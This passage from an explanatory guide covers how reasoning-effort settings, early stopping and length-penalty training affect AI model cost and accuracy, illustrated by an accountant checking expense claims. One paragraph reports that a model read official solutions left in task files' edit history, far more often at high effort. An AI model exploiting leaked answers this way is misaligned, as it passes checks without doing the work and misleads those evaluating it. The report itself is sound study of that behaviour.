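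The highest setting is rarely the best starting point. Anthropic advises customers to start Claude Fable 5.2 at "high", because that setting already gives most of the gain and gains above it are uneven. It also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at "low" is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts, which matters to anyone using it to review claims. The same setting may not be equivalent on two models, as Anthropic says of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, so the accountant should repeat her tests when she changes models.

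An effort setting influences how much the model writes without capping it. Customers can also set a hard limit on tokens, but OpenAI warns that a model may reach it before writing any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning.

Raising a model's effort level doesn't always reduce its use of shortcuts, because the model can use some of the extra effort to find a better one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* included programming tasks whose files happened to contain the official solution in their edit history. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting in the study. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

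### Choosing the effort for each question

Using one setting for all claims spends too much effort on simple ones or too little on hard ones, so some systems choose case by case. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides on each request whether to reason before answering, and at medium effort may skip reasoning for simple questions. Customers can use an instruction to change how readily Claude reasons, but the wording can matter. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting first, then measuring answer quality on a sample of real requests.

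Models are less good at choosing their own effort level in advance. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that models picking a level from a task's description did not do consistently better than picking at random.

A better approach was to try each task at the model's lowest setting first, and retry at the highest only if an outside check found the first answer wrong. On all four benchmarks, all eight models solved at least as many tasks this way as they did when always using the highest setting. Including the cost of second attempts, the median saving was 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on the programming tasks with the history removed. On a test of work in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, but four of the eight models cost more.

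The comparison favours escalation because escalation gets two attempts and a check that catches wrong answers. If a model solves a task 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, two tries with such a check succeed 84% of the time, even if more effort doesn't improve accuracy. Escalation achieves the saving only where a comparable check exists. The accountant can use a program to check sums, but has no such check for whether a dinner was a business expense.

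Turning reasoning off can also cost more money. On terminal tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call reprocesses the growing record of earlier work, so running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as running at low effort.

### Stopping early and using a program

A system can also stop a chain of thought once its forced answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Caldarella et al., 2026) reports that one version of this rule cut token use by 32%, but one stop in nine came before the model would have changed its answer. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, and only 16 preserved a right answer that it would have lost. The net loss was 139 right answers in about 1,900 stops, or roughly seven percentage points. A stricter version made fewer such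 errors but cut token use by only 8%.

The saving also excludes the tokens used by the forced answers. Nguyen and colleagues count these tokens in their comparison of ten methods, and the accountant should count them in hers.

*Settle* (2026) avoids the forced answers by training the model to stop by itself. The training examples stop once the answer is stable, meaning that every later forced answer agrees with it, so the model learns to drop reasoning that made no difference to the answer. The trained model scored 7.03 points higher than the original model capped at 4,096 tokens, and used 6.8% fewer tokens. The comparison is weak, though, because a cap cuts off chains that haven't reached an answer yet.

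For exact arithmetic, a program is usually the better remedy. On the sorting puzzles described earlier, models that could call a solver did far better than models that only reasoned. The accountant can have the model read the amounts from the receipts and leave the addition to a spreadsheet, which costs almost nothing and never rounds or skips amounts. The remaining errors are then misread amounts, which she can test for separately. She should run the spreadsheet on every claim instead of letting the model decide when to use it, because Anthropic says lower effort also leads to fewer tool calls.

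### How a length reward works

Developers can also change the habit itself through training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. Attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely. A length reward adds a penalty for long answers:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 − penalty rate × tokens above a target length

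The penalty applies only to right answers in the version described by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, which addresses a weakness of fixed penalties. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and the target is 1,000 tokens:

| Attempt | Reward with a fixed rate (0.2 per 1,000 tokens) | Reward with SmartThinker's rate (about 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
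| Right, 1,200 tokens | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.66 |

With the fixed rate, the 4,000-token attempt falls below the average, so training discourages it even though it is correct. SmartThinker recalculates the rate for each group and uses the highest rate that keeps every correct answer at or above the average.

It also estimates the target for each problem, as the length at which an attempt is most likely to be right. If the lengths of all attempts and of the right ones both follow bell curves, and the right ones vary less, then

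target = (V × m − v × M) ÷ (V − v)

where M and V are the mean and variance of all the lengths, and m and v those of the right ones. If all attempts average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the right ones average 2,600 with a standard deviation of 800, the target is about 1,900 tokens.

Hu and colleagues call the bell curves highly idealized, and they estimate them from only eight attempts. The target may also partly reflect bad starts, like other comparisons of several attempts at one question. Yet the results are good. These are averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

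| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 9,980 | 5,169 | 60.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 8,463 | 5,382 | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13,040 | 7,747 | 88.5% | 89.0% |

The models used 36% to 48% fewer tokens. The accuracy gains are so small that it is safest to conclude only that accuracy did not fall. The largest gain, a relative improvement of 16.6% for the 7B model on the 2025 AIME, amounts to seven more right answers out of 120. With a fixed penalty rate, the smallest model's reasoning chains became even shorter, at 3,644 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 57.5%. Cutting its reasoning off at about 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 41.9%.

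The method does not directly push the model to shorten its reasoning on problems it always solves, where extra reasoning is most clearly wasted. When every attempt is correct, any length penalty would push the longest attempt's score below the average, so the penalty rate drops to zero. The smallest model still halved the length of its reasoning on the relatively easy MATH problems, perhaps because the shorter reasoning it learned on harder problems carried over.

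A shortcut can also save less money than its extra errors cost. In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for ending their reasoning at the first correct answer and penalised them for ending before it. The reasoning became about half as long, and accuracy fell by about 2% in relative terms. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 7B model used 1,392 fewer tokens per problem, but its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.1%. At $10 per million tokens, that saves 1.4 cents per problem, which is worth the 3.5-point drop in accuracy only if an error costs less than about 40 cents.

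De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) developed the closest training equivalent of the value of computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes their reward as the increase in the log probability of the correct answer due to the chain of thought, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained this way wrote less on easier problems and more on harder ones.

Whichever reward the developer uses, the accountant should check again that she can learn something from the shorter chains.

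### Teaching a model what to attempt

A length reward improves one answer at a time, so it doesn't teach a model to leave a hopeless problem for a better one. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model to do this on papers of three mathematics problems with one shared token budget. The model had to take the problems in order. Training had two stages:

1. The model learned to predict, before each problem, whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or whether to skip it. The researchers labelled a problem "skip" if the model had failed it in every sampled attempt.
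2. Reinforcement learning then gave a point for each right answer, but only if the model had also predicted its cost correctly.

The scores below are out of 3, on papers that put the harder problems first. The third row shows the same two stages without cost predictions.

| | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Training without cost predictions | 0.68 | 1.19 |

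Predicting token use helped when the budget was tight, but at 1,024 tokens plain training did slightly better. Not all of the improvement came from better allocation. With 4,096 tokens, when the budget should seldom matter, the trained model scored 1.13 and the original 0.64, so training had also made the model better at solving the problems or at presenting its answers in the required form.

The method is still a promising way to address the poor allocation that larger models showed in exams. Its predictions matched the level of resources actually used 87% to 92% of the time. Its main weakness is that a skip is final, whereas a sensible person might try a problem briefly before giving up. In the accountant's case, skipping a claim could mean sending it to a clerk.

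### Two opposite mistakes

An overseer can mistakenly correct a shortcut that works. She sees that the model left out steps and demands thorough reasoning, although the answers were already good enough. The sign of this mistake is that the model does more work but gets the same results. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, going from low to very high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly doubled its checking steps, from 6.6 to 12.3, on terminal tasks that it passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings.

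She can also excuse a fallacy because it usually works. The overall score is then high, but the errors are concentrated in one kind of case, recur when she repeats the test, and increase when she breaks the cue the model relies on. The rough sum was 95.15% accurate overall but 60% accurate on long claims. The models trained with a planted signal were a more extreme case, scoring almost perfectly until the signal changed.

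A single average can lead to either mistake, so the accountant should count corrected verdicts, spoiled verdicts and costs separately for each kind of claim.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| More reasoning costs more than the errors it prevents, on every kind of claim | Accept the shortcut |
| It pays only on claims she can recognise in advance | Limit the shortcut to the others |
| It pays on nearly all claims | Raise the effort, or retrain the model if she can |
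| The task is exact arithmetic | Use a program |
| Longer reasoning lowers accuracy | Keep it short and add an independent check |
| The same error returns on every run | Repair that kind of case; don't rely on repeated votes |
| Employees can exploit the rule | Correct it, even if past losses were small |
| The difference is no larger than chance would produce | Keep the cheaper setting and test more claims, above all where errors are expensive |
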